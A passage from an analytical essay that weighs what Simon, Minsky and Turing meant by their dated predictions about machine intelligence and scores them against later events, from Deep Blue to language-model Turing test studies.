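A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if he gives up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 10 units of analysis or 4 units of digging, and a person can produce 1 unit of analysis or 2 of digging. The machine is better at both, but for each unit of digging it gives up 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 units of analysis, while the person gives up only 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in digging.

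| Who digs | Machine's hour | Person's hour | Total analysis | Total digging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | All analysis | All digging | 10 | 2 |
| Machine | Half analysis, half digging | All analysis | 6 | 2 |

The firm gets four more units of analysis if the person digs. An hour of his digging frees half an hour of the machine's time, enough for five units of analysis. So the firm has a good reason to employ him, even though its machine digs twice as fast.

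The result would be the same if the machine were a thousand times as good at digging and five thousand times as good at analysis. A person has a comparative advantage in something unless the machine is better at every job by exactly the same factor. So Simon's prediction that people would keep a comparative advantage would be true at almost any level of machine ability. His list of jobs shows where he thought machines would compare least favorably with people, but not whether he expected machines to be better or worse than people at those jobs.

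Simon's argument depends on machines being scarce or expensive, since a firm with unlimited free machines would have no reason to save half an hour. But an expensive machine can still be capable of any work.

Simon's own example, which Langlois (2002) quotes from the essay on the corporation in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, has the same structure. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon wrote, firms would employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers. Likewise, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the executives would handle the grievances. In all four jobs, the computer is at least ten times faster than the person.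 Simon evidently thought people could still have work even if machines outdid them at everything.

One account of his view does suggest a conflict. *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, cites the 1965 book and explains that people and machines can both be fully employed "regardless of their relative productivity". But it ends with people doing the tasks "which can only be done by people". If Simon wrote that, he was contradicting his twenty-year sentence. It is more likely a loose paraphrase, because the principle does not require that any such tasks exist.

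Economists have judged the essay more kindly than AI's critics have judged the sentence. The economist Langlois thinks the essay has held up remarkably well, in contrast to Simon's "better-known predictions" about AI. Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call it "remarkably prescient" compared with most other predictions, though a little too optimistic. Both are praising Simon's forecast about jobs, which turned out well partly because his forecast about technology failed. People did go on driving earth-movers and cutting hair after 1980, but mostly because no machine could do these jobs, not because firms had better uses for machines that could.

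### What does narrow the claim

Simon did limit the technical claim to what machines would be capable of, and he wrote in the essay that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". Turing had likewise predicted only that it would be possible to program a computer to play the imitation game. To refute Simon, a critic therefore has to find a job that no machine could have done at any price, not just point to the millions of people at work in 1980.

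In the essay Simon also limited his claim to organisations. He expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would be technically able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". That excludes bringing up children at home and writing poems for pleasure, but it covers most intellectual work, because organisations employ chemists, lawyers and designers.

More importantly, Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural. Human-level AI would be one machine able to do the full range of intellectual work, but Simon's sentence would be true even with a different machine for each job. AGIRecord counts the prediction as wrong because no "general-purpose machine" could do arbitrary human work by 1985, which is a stricter test than his words require. The prediction fails the easier test too, because no machine in 1980 could teach a class or repair an old roof.

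Simon also pointed out in the essay that designers can make a machine work in a complicated environment either by making it adaptable or by simplifying the environment. Langlois illustrates this with the American West. The early explorers crossed it on foot, but a locomotive could not cross the rough ground, so the railway companies laid tracks. If we count this as machines doing the explorers' work, then machines can do a job without having the abilities that people use for it. Simon could then have believed that machines would soon do "any work" without believing that they would be anywhere near as versatile as people.

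In 1960 Simon thought that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain. He wrote that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". This is a forecast of something very close to human-level AI by 1970. The more charitable reading, that he meant specialised machines in simplified surroundings, doesn't fit, because the forecast concerns the abilities themselves.

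These lines are better evidence of what Simon meant than the list of surviving jobs, and they count against Muehlhauser's reading. They also help explain why the list is mostly work for eyes, hands and legs. Simon may have allowed twenty years for "any work" because he expected machines to take longer to match people's physical abilities than their mental ones, though he did not say so.

Simon still might not have meant everything that people now mean by human-level AI. Problem-solving and information-handling do not obviously include a nurse's sympathy or a salesman's charm. But he also predicted that, within the same period, there would be a tested theory of how human thinking interacts with emotions, attitudes and values.

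### Did Simon believe the date?

The essay's occasion favours the literal reading. The symposium was about management in 1985, and its organisers gave Simon the question in his title, so they were asking him for a forecast. An audience there to hear about the future would naturally take a date as an estimate. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and office work, traces artificial intelligence itself to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations, so Simon was not an outsider trying to startle managers.

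Simon gave two reasons for what he called his "general predictions". Programmers could now write complex information-processing programs, and engineers were quickly learning to automate factory and clerical work. These are reasons to expect machines to take on more kinds of work, but as in 1957, they don't imply any particular number of years. Still, his remark that failure within a decade "would be surprising" is a plainer statement of confidence than anything in the 1957 speech, where he said only that he was "willing to make" his predictions. The 1960 forecast was also much bolder, because in 1957 he had given a computer ten years to become chess champion, and in 1960 he gave computers ten years to match the brain at solving problems in general.

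The best evidence against the literal reading is what Simon said about incomes. *Automation Anxiety* (Technology Job Is No Excuse, 2013) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner's review of the 1965 book. Heilbroner scoffed at Simon's forecast that the average family would have $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, and thought people would run out of things to want. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) replied that he expected incomes to average $14,000 in 1986 and twice that in 2006, and doubted either he or Heilbroner would find such sums hard to spend.

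For incomes to double between 1986 and 2006, they have to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year:

1.035²⁰ ≈ 2.

Heilbroner put Simon's assumption at three per cent. Either figure is healthy but ordinary growth, and Simon applied it to a period that would begin six years after machines became capable of any work. He also told Heilbroner that the economic problems of "this generation and the next" were problems of scarcity, and he called automation a "bogeyman".

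Simon could have reconciled the two forecasts by supposing that the machines would be too expensive for most uses. His argument about jobs needs the same assumption. But machines capable of any work could also design and build more machines, and it is hard to see why they would stay expensive until 2006. Good had seen this in 1959, when he wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one and that an "explosion" would follow.

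Simon probably believed both forecasts and had never worked out what the one about machines implied for the one about incomes. He may instead have privately expected the machines to take much longer than he had said in public, and relied on that expectation when he thought about incomes. But nothing else he wrote in 1960 suggests this, and he reprinted the twenty-year sentence in the book that Heilbroner reviewed.

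## What did Minsky mean by "within a generation"?

Minsky first put a limit on how long machine intelligence would take in 1961, a year after Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Muehlhauser quotes the remark next to the better-known one of 1967, in which Minsky said he was "convinced" that most of the problem would be solved within a generation.

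### Within our lifetime

Minsky's 1961 claim went further than Simon's in one respect, because it had machines surpassing people rather than only matching them. But it was also much harder to prove wrong, since "may" can describe something with a one-in-five chance of happening, and a lifetime has no fixed length. Minsky was 33 and could have expected to live until about 2000. He died in January 2016, at 88, and his youngest listeners may still be alive.

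In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January of the same year, Minsky wrote that problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and "quite possibly" dominate it. He gave no date, and said that his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring". He admitted that a visitor from another planet would find only a few machines doing anything that might count as intellectual work. These machines proved rather undistinguished theorems, occasionally beat their designers at games, or told hand-printed letters apart.

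The paper also helps to explain why he was optimistic in spite of this. Suppose that a problem takes twenty steps to solve and that there are ten choices at each step. A machine that tries everything may have to make

10²⁰ trials.

If it can first find four halfway points that divide the route into five stretches of four steps each, it needs only

5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 trials.

One good idea about planning made the search two quadrillion times shorter. Minsky did not expect faster computers to help nearly as much. He calculated that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search every line of play in chess.

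Someone who had done this arithmetic could reasonably expect progress to come in leaps, and a field that had just begun to look for such ideas might soon find several. But the arithmetic shows only how much an idea would be worth, not how long people would take to find it. Minsky also warned that any simple scheme for building an intelligent machine would fail "rather sharply" once the problems became moderately difficult. In 1961 he had good reasons to think the work would succeed, but hardly any basis for predicting when.

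### Thirty years, if people work hard

Minsky made another dated prediction between the two famous ones. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would be smarter than men in many ways. Minsky conceded that this would take very smart men working very long hours. He also said that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". He thought it might take five years with hard work, but "if we loaf, we may never have it".

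Because of that condition, Minsky's forecasts are closer to plans than to timelines in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. His remark about loafing sounds like a laboratory director encouraging people to join in, which suits the manifesto reading. But he gave different numbers for different amounts of effort, and someone who wanted only a slogan would have given a single number.

Burck put Minsky, Newell and Simon among the "optimistic extremists", but the moderates did not sound very different. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote a program that beat him at checkers, thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. That would be harder than Minsky's "reasonable" conversation, yet Samuel allowed only twice as long for it. According to Burck, Simon still stood by his 1957 forecast with three years to go. That is better evidence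 that Simon meant the ten-year deadline than anything he said after it had passed.

When Burck quoted Minsky's 1961 sentence about the coming era, he left out "strongly influenced" and kept only the possibility that machines would dominate it. He gave the thirty-year figure in his own words, not as a quotation, so Minsky may have hedged it more than the article shows.

| Year | Time allowed | Event | How sure he sounded |
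|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Our lifetime | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | "May" |
| 1964 | Thirty years | Computers are in many ways smarter than men | Predicted it, if smart people work very long hours |
| 1964 | Ten years, or five with hard work | A machine can hold a reasonable conversation | "May" |
| 1967 | A generation | Few kinds of intellectual work are beyond machines, and the problem of AI is substantially solved | "I am convinced" |

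Minsky's predictions became more confident but less ambitious between 1961 and 1967. In 1961 he thought it possible that machines would surpass us in general intelligence. In 1967 he predicted that they would do most kinds of intellectual work, which is a much smaller achievement. Anyone who says Minsky was convinced in the 1960s that machines would soon surpass us is combining the 1961 prediction with the confidence of the 1967 one.

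### The sentence of 1967

Minsky's 1967 prediction is on the second page of a textbook about what computing machines can and cannot do in principle. He had just listed "the beginnings", which were machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would be left outside "the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

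Minsky (1967) did not say how long a generation is, but he also used the word in the preface to *Computation*, where he wrote that man had "within a single generation" found himself sharing the world with computers. Engineers had built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, so that generation had lasted between twenty and twenty-five years. Counting forward from 1967 gives a deadline of about 1987 to 1992. Allowing thirty years gives 1997, and the prediction that Burck reported had a deadline of 1994. Minsky probably had the late 1980s or the 1990s in mind, and the exact year makes little difference.

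It is harder to say what he thought would happen. "Few compartments" allows for exceptions, so Minsky could have been right even if machines still could not write good poetry. He might also have counted a field as within "the machine's realm" once machines did something useful there, or only once they did the work as well as people. On the weaker reading, the prediction nearly came true. By 1986 the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year with an expert system that configured customers' orders, and by 1988 it had forty expert systems in use.

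The second half of the sentence is harder to satisfy. Separate programs that play chess, prove theorems and configure orders would not amount to having "substantially solved" the problem of creating intelligence. But researchers could solve the problem without building an intelligent machine. In 1967 engineers had substantially solved the problem of reaching the Moon, though nobody had been there. If researchers in 1992 had understood how to make an intelligent machine but couldn't afford to build one, Minsky could fairly have claimed success.

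| Possible outcome by the 1990s | Few compartments left? | Problem substantially solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful specialised programs in most fields, none of them general | Only on the weaker interpretation | No |
| Researchers know how to build a general machine, but it costs too much | Arguably not yet | Yes |
| Machines match people at most intellectual work, with some exceptions | Yes | Yes |
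| One machine matches people at all of it | Yes | Yes, and more than he promised |

Minsky's sentence therefore committed him to something just short of human-level AI, because he joined its two halves as if they described the same achievement. Only the last two outcomes clearly satisfy both halves, and the first outcome is the one that occurred.

Minsky's "I am convinced" is the strongest expression of belief that any of the founders attached to a date. Simon was "willing to make" his predictions of 1957, and Turing said "I believe". The setting also favours a literal reading, because Minsky was writing for students reading a mathematics book, who did not need provoking. The sentence might have attracted some of them to the field, but Minsky could have hoped for that and still meant what he wrote.

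The preface makes it difficult to treat "within a generation" as a considered estimate. Minsky wrote there that nobody could yet produce a book saying systematically what these machines could and could not do. Scientists lacked the tools to think about such devices properly, and the methods were developing too rapidly for anyone to interpret the results usefully. If so, the results of 1967 could not show how far the field would get by 1992. He was surer that there was "no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man", which is a claim about what is eventually possible. Minsky seems to have been convinced of it, and to have added "within a generation" because he felt that things were moving fast.

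There is some evidence that people in Minsky's laboratory felt pushed to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, who had been Minsky's student and succeeded him as its director, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But the 1967 sentence appeared in a textbook, and funding agencies do not award grants on the basis of textbooks, so this pressure is less likely to have affected it. Winston's obituary, *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*, describes a man who championed the idea that computers would "someday" think like us and surpass us, and who had no patience with doubters. This supports reading the 1967 sentence as sincere, though "someday" gives no date.

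### The record without *Life*

Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), published in *Life*, attributed to Minsky a forecast that a machine of average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. If Minsky said this, he expected such a machine by 1978 at the latest, and had brought his deadline forward by fifteen or twenty years since the textbook appeared three years earlier.

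Muehlhauser collects reasons to doubt that the quotation is genuine. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a scientist who worked on the robot in the article, said that many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context" and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser could not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so we don't know whether it objected to the years, the description of the machine or the whole quotation. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

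Minsky sometimes joked when people asked him for dates. In an interview extract on the blog Afflictor, *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With The Intangibles Of Humanness?*, he answers a question about jealous machines by saying that we could be five minutes away from one, but that it would be too stupid for us to notice. If he had made a similar joke to Darrach, we would expect him to say that Darrach had missed it, but he said that Darrach had invented the quotation.

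One detail in the article counts against the prediction. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year "crash attack" on learning, trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. This remark is more believable than most of the article because it undercuts Darrach's story. A researcher facing that difficulty in 1970 would have been rash to promise a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978.

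Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's predictions from 1961 to 1967 are fairly consistent, and none of his deadlines for general ability falls before the late 1980s. His predictions were also near the optimistic end of expert opinion. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines would show adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within twenty years, or by 1992. Another 32 per cent said twenty to fifty years, and the rest said longer. Setting the quotation aside therefore removes the most extreme prediction in the literature from Minsky's record, but the textbook prediction remains, and he never disowned it in any source that Muehlhauser cites.

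### Four to four hundred years

Minsky also described what he used to think in the 1997 interview. Stork (1998) printed it as "Scientist on the Set" in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Minsky said that he had "believed in realism", and summed this up with John McCarthy's remark that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

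We can compare this range with the textbook by asking how likely it makes success within a generation. The answer depends on how we spread the probability. If every year between the fourth and the four-hundredth is equally likely, the chance of success within 25 years is

(25 − 4) ÷ (400 − 4) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. A range that wide more naturally means that each doubling of the time is equally likely, so that success between four and eight years has the same chance as success between 200 and 400. The chance is then

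ln(25 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(400 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.40.

Even on the second calculation, Minsky would have thought that a generation was probably too short. McCarthy may have meant the range only as a way of saying that nobody knows, but Minsky would not have written "I am convinced" if he had believed that.

The range also seems to come from a later period. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky repeating it is a 1981 article. McCarthy said something similar in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. The following year he gave the same range for domestic robots. He appeared more optimistic in the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

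Minsky's laboratory seems to have become less hopeful in the same years. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, visited it as a first-year student in 1974, found it growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence might be close. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult". We would expect people there to start talking about four hundred years at this point.

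Two points count in Minsky's favour. Stork's interview concerned the *Life* quotation, so Minsky was describing his views in about 1970, and he might have become more cautious since 1967. He had also told *Fortune* in 1964 that a conversing machine might take five years, ten years or for ever, depending on how hard people worked. That is similar in spirit to the later range of four to four hundred years, and is the best sign that he did not simply invent his realism of 1970 afterwards. But in the same article he predicted that computers would be smarter than men in many ways within thirty years, which is well towards the hopeful end of that range.

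Minsky also remembered being cautious with Stanley Kubrick, who consulted him about *2001* before the film came out in 1968. In a recording published by Web of Stories, he says Kubrick asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. He replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. If he said that, he did not believe the sentence in his textbook, because a machine that does not understand what it says leaves most of the intellect outside its realm, and 2001 is 34 years after 1967. However, he told the story after he knew how computers had developed, and added that his forecast "turned out to be true". His recollection also fits badly with what he told Burck in 1964 about a machine that could converse within ten years.

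### What went wrong, according to Minsky

Minsky did not claim later that the problem had been substantially solved. In 1984, seventeen years after his prediction, he and the AI researcher Roger Schank told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. They thought real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs. Expert systems were the best evidence for the weaker interpretation of "few compartments", so Minsky would not have accepted that interpretation as a defence of his prediction.

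The journalist John Horgan went to interview Minsky in 1993, a year after a generation of 25 years would have ended. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that colleagues warned him not to ask too bluntly about the "falling fortunes" of AI because Minsky might be defensive or even hostile. This could suggest that Minsky meant his prediction literally, since people seldom become defensive about a slogan. But he had spent his life on the field and could have been sensitive about its reputation without caring about one sentence in a textbook.

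By 2003 Minsky was accusing his colleagues of giving up on building a fully autonomous thinking machine, according to a news report copied on Slashdot. The report quotes him as telling an audience at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called the comments "surprising and disappointing" and said that the previous fifteen years had been very exciting.

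Minsky's complaint resembles Simon's excuse that the expected effort on computer chess never came. The excuse is better in Minsky's case because he had said in 1964, well before he needed it, that people who loafed might never get their machine. But it covers only what he told *Fortune*. In 1967 he wrote that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation, without making this conditional on hard work.

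## How does the choice of reading change the track record?

To score a dated prediction, we need to know whether the event happened, and when. Some of the founders' wording is loose enough that a generous reader and a strict one can date the same event decades apart.

### Chess and mathematics

The chess prediction has the clearest outcome. Its ten-year deadline passed in 1967, when the best program, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack Six, could beat most casual players. In December 1989, Deep Thought won all four games against David Levy, an International Master who had been challenging programmers for twenty years to beat him. But Kasparov easily beat the same machine that year. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

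Simon's mathematics prediction has at least three possible dates of fulfilment, because he said that a computer would both discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The theorem was important, but mathematicians had conjectured it in the 1850s, and Appel and Haken devised the proof strategy.

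A program called EQP came closer in October 1996. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory ran it on the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about the axioms of Boolean algebra. EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days, but a person had supplied the statement to prove.

If the computer must also discover the statement it proves, the first case probably dates from 2025. That May, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard 1969 method needs. Nobody had told the system that 48 was possible, though people can reasonably doubt that the result is important. By 2026 AI systems were also proving open statements, usually ones that people had posed. The Robbins proof of 1996 is a fair compromise, because the program did the hard part alone. All three dates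 fall after 1967.

### Music and psychology

Simon's claim that the music prediction came true before 1967 rests on the opinions of a few musicians. The case for 1997 is better. That year an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by a program the composer David Cope had written. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. But they were not critics, and much of the aesthetic value of the program's piece may come from Bach, so a strict reader could say that the question is still open.

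The psychology prediction has not come true on any natural reading. Some psychologists write their theories as programs, but most theories in psychology are still verbal claims or statistical relations between measurements, and they do not describe the characteristics of any program.

### Turing's five minutes

Turing's prediction came due in 2000. That January, Dartmouth College held a contest in which no judge mistook a computer for a person. James Moor, the philosopher who coordinated it, saw no dramatic improvement in the programs, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says there is "little doubt" that Turing would have been disappointed.

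*The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) treats the result as disconfirming the prediction, but it also notes that there were no serious competitors from AI, which weakens the conclusion. Turing predicted only that it would be possible to program such a machine, and a contest that serious researchers ignore doesn't show whether anyone could have built one. Still, nobody had a better candidate in 2000. Eight years later, the contest for the same prize was held at the University of Reading. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* reports, from almost a hundred test results, that again no machine in the final fooled interrogators 30 per cent of the time.

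The earliest claim of success came in June 2014, at the Royal Society in London. Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The organisers announced a pass in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers mistook Turing's forecast for his criterion. They are right about the test, but the organisers' threshold is the correct one for scoring the forecast.

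A better objection is that thirty judges are too few. A program that fools one judge in four on average would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. Temtsin and colleagues add that judges may have made allowances for a foreign child. Turing set no rule against posing as a child, but the pose makes the result a poor guide to how well the program could converse.

The evidence became much stronger with large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. In a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a model, then guessed which it was. Players who faced a model guessed correctly 60 per cent of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026). The short chats made it easier for the models to pass as human, and each player met one partner instead of comparing two.

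Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in March 2025, used a design much closer to Turing's. An interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The interrogators were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers recruited through Prolific. The machines included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told some of the language models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

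| Experiment | Machine | Length of game | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 5 minutes | 67% |
| Online game, 2023 | Several language models | 2 minutes | 60% |
| Jones and Bergen, 1,023 games | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Same | LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Same | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Same | LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 62% |
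| Same | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen, 396 further games | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 37 games | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 97% |

Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Both language models met this threshold overall even without a persona, although interrogators still identified them correctly more than half the time. They narrowly missed it among the undergraduates, who were right 72 to 74 per cent of the time.

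ELIZA also came surprisingly close. It fooled the online workers in 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have taken it past Turing's figure. A determined team might therefore have met the forecast by 2000 if anyone had tried. But ELIZA did worse with the undergraduates, and some interrogators picked it because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be. Nobody in 2000 had such expectations, so we can't infer from the experiment how ELIZA would have done then.

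Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result. Their interrogators took as long as they liked, about 14 minutes on average, and identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's game between a man and a woman, and interrogators were right only 16 times out of 37. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's standard.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Temtsin and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and instructed it to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying several. In Jones and Bergen's study, a similar model, GPT-4o, did no better without a persona than ELIZA. Temtsin and colleagues were also testing Turing's criterion, which has no time limit, and only four of their games ended within five minutes. Interrogators were right in all four, but that is too few games to estimate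 how often they would be right.

Turing's forecast came true in 2014 on a generous count and by 2025 on a sound one. People still dispute whether any machine has passed the Turing test itself.

One part of the forecast did not come true in 2025. Turing had in mind a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. The LLaMa model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and if each takes 16 digits it needs

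405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² digits,

about 6,500 times what Turing allowed. Eugene Goostman may have fitted within his limit, which is one reason to keep 2014 on the list.

Turing said in 1952 that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This estimate may instead have been too pessimistic, since about 74 years later GPT-5 did better than chance in fifteen-minute games with unrestricted questions. It could still be right for an interrogator as expert as Newman.

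### The broad claims in late 2026

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do has not come true, 46 years after its deadline. No machine can yet rewire an old house or nurse a patient through the night. His other forecast of 1960, that computers would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade, is harder to judge. Language models now write programs, prove theorems and answer questions in most academic subjects. If this is enough, computers reached that level in the mid-2020s, but if a machine must match people at all problem solving and information handling, none has done so yet.

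Minsky's sentence of 1967 raises the same difficulty. On its weaker interpretation, few compartments of intellect remained outside the machine's realm by the mid-2020s. It is less clear that anyone has "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence, partly because people don't agree on what a solution would be. Temtsin and colleagues mention that the definition of artificial general intelligence matters in a $13 billion contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the two companies have yet to agree on one.

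Minsky's 1964 remark that a machine might hold a reasonable conversation within ten years has a clearer outcome. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and few people who used it would deny that it could hold one. Jones and Bergen's experiments give a more cautious date of 2025.

### How late were they?

If a predicted event has not happened, its delay ratio (time taken divided by time allowed) is only a lower limit, which grows every year.

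| Prediction | Years allowed | Generous date | Strict date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: five-minute game | 50 | 2014 | 2025 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess | 10 | 1997 | 1997 | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: theorem | 10 | 1976 | 2025 | 1.9 to 6.8 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music | 10 | Before 1967 | 1997 or later | Under 1 to 4 or more |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology | 10 | Not yet | Not yet | 6.9 and rising |
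| Simon, 1960: the brain's problem-solving | 10 | Mid-2020s | Not yet | 6.5 or more |
| Simon, 1960: any work | 20 | Not yet | Not yet | 3.3 and rising |
| Minsky, 1964: conversation | 10 | 2022 | 2025 | About 6 |
| Minsky, 1967: a generation, taken as 25 years | 25 | Mid-2020s | Not yet | 2.3 or more |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence (disputed) | 8 | Not yet | Not yet | 7 and rising |

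Turing's ratio is the best of those that are reasonably certain. At least one forecaster, writing before 2000 in a text headed Kurzweil Technologies, expected a machine to pass between 2020 and 2070, which would put Turing off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The forecaster thought this "not bad" for such a long forecast. The well-supported date for a pass, 2025, falls near the start of that period, although the forecaster was probably thinking of a harder test than Turing's five minutes at 70 per cent.

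For the same delay, the ratio is smaller when the forecaster allowed more time. Simon's chess champion arrived thirty years late and Turing's conversing machine twenty-five years late, but Turing's ratio is much smaller because he had allowed five times as long. The delay in years would matter more to someone who had planned a career around the prediction, while the ratio would be more useful for correcting the next forecast.

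The ratios vary too much to support a rule such as multiplying any founder's date by four. Simon's factor of four for chess also fits the Robbins proof and the Oregon concert, since all three events fell within about fourteen months of each other, but only with the middle date for the theorem and a debatable one for the music. The other ratios run from 1.3 to 7. Armstrong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the spread. They distinguish goals that need only grind, meaning hard work and resources that people are confident will be enough, from goals that need insight. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but nobody can schedule insight. Chess turned out to need a good deal of grind, in the form of faster machines, while the founders' broader predictions probably depended more on insight.

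### Every prediction under each reading

A delay ratio is the same whatever the author meant, but whether the delay counts as a mistake depends on the reading. On the literal reading, a prediction succeeds if the event happened by the date. On the manifesto reading, it should be judged by whether researchers ever reached the goal and whether the programme it announced led them there. On the provocation reading, it succeeds if the audience responded, and whether the event happened hardly matters.

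| Prediction | Literal | Manifesto | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: five-minute game by 2000 | Missed by 14 to 25 years | Reached, by machines that learned from text | Succeeded, though the replies ignore the date |
| Turing: ordinary talk of thinking machines by 2000 | Unsettled, because nobody measured it | Not a research goal | Succeeded, in the same sense |
| Simon and Newell: chess by 1967 | Missed by 30 years | Reached, partly by another route | Succeeded: Bellman replied within months |
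| Simon and Newell: theorem by 1967 | Missed by 9 to 58 years | Reached | Succeeded, same reply |
| Simon and Newell: music by 1967 | Met on Simon's count, otherwise missed | Reached, or nearly | Succeeded, same reply |
| Simon and Newell: psychology by 1967 | Missed | Not reached | Succeeded: psychologists objected |
| Simon: the brain's problem-solving by 1970 | Missed | Reached in part | Little sign of a reply |
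| Simon: any work by 1980 | Missed | Not reached | Succeeded, mostly with later critics |
| Minsky, 1961: "may" surpass us in our lifetime | Too hedged to miss | Not reached | Little sign of a reply |
| Minsky, 1964: "may" converse by 1974 | Did not happen, but hedged | Reached in the 2020s | Little sign of a reply |
| Minsky, 1967: a generation | Missed | Reached in part | Little sign of a reply |
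| *Life*, 1970 | Missed, if Minsky said it | Not reached | Provoked Minsky himself |

Read literally, seven of the predictions clearly failed, and only the one about music could be said to have come true on time. Read as a manifesto, most of them succeeded at least partly. The manifesto reading also exposes a different kind of failure, because a manifesto recommends a method as well as a goal.

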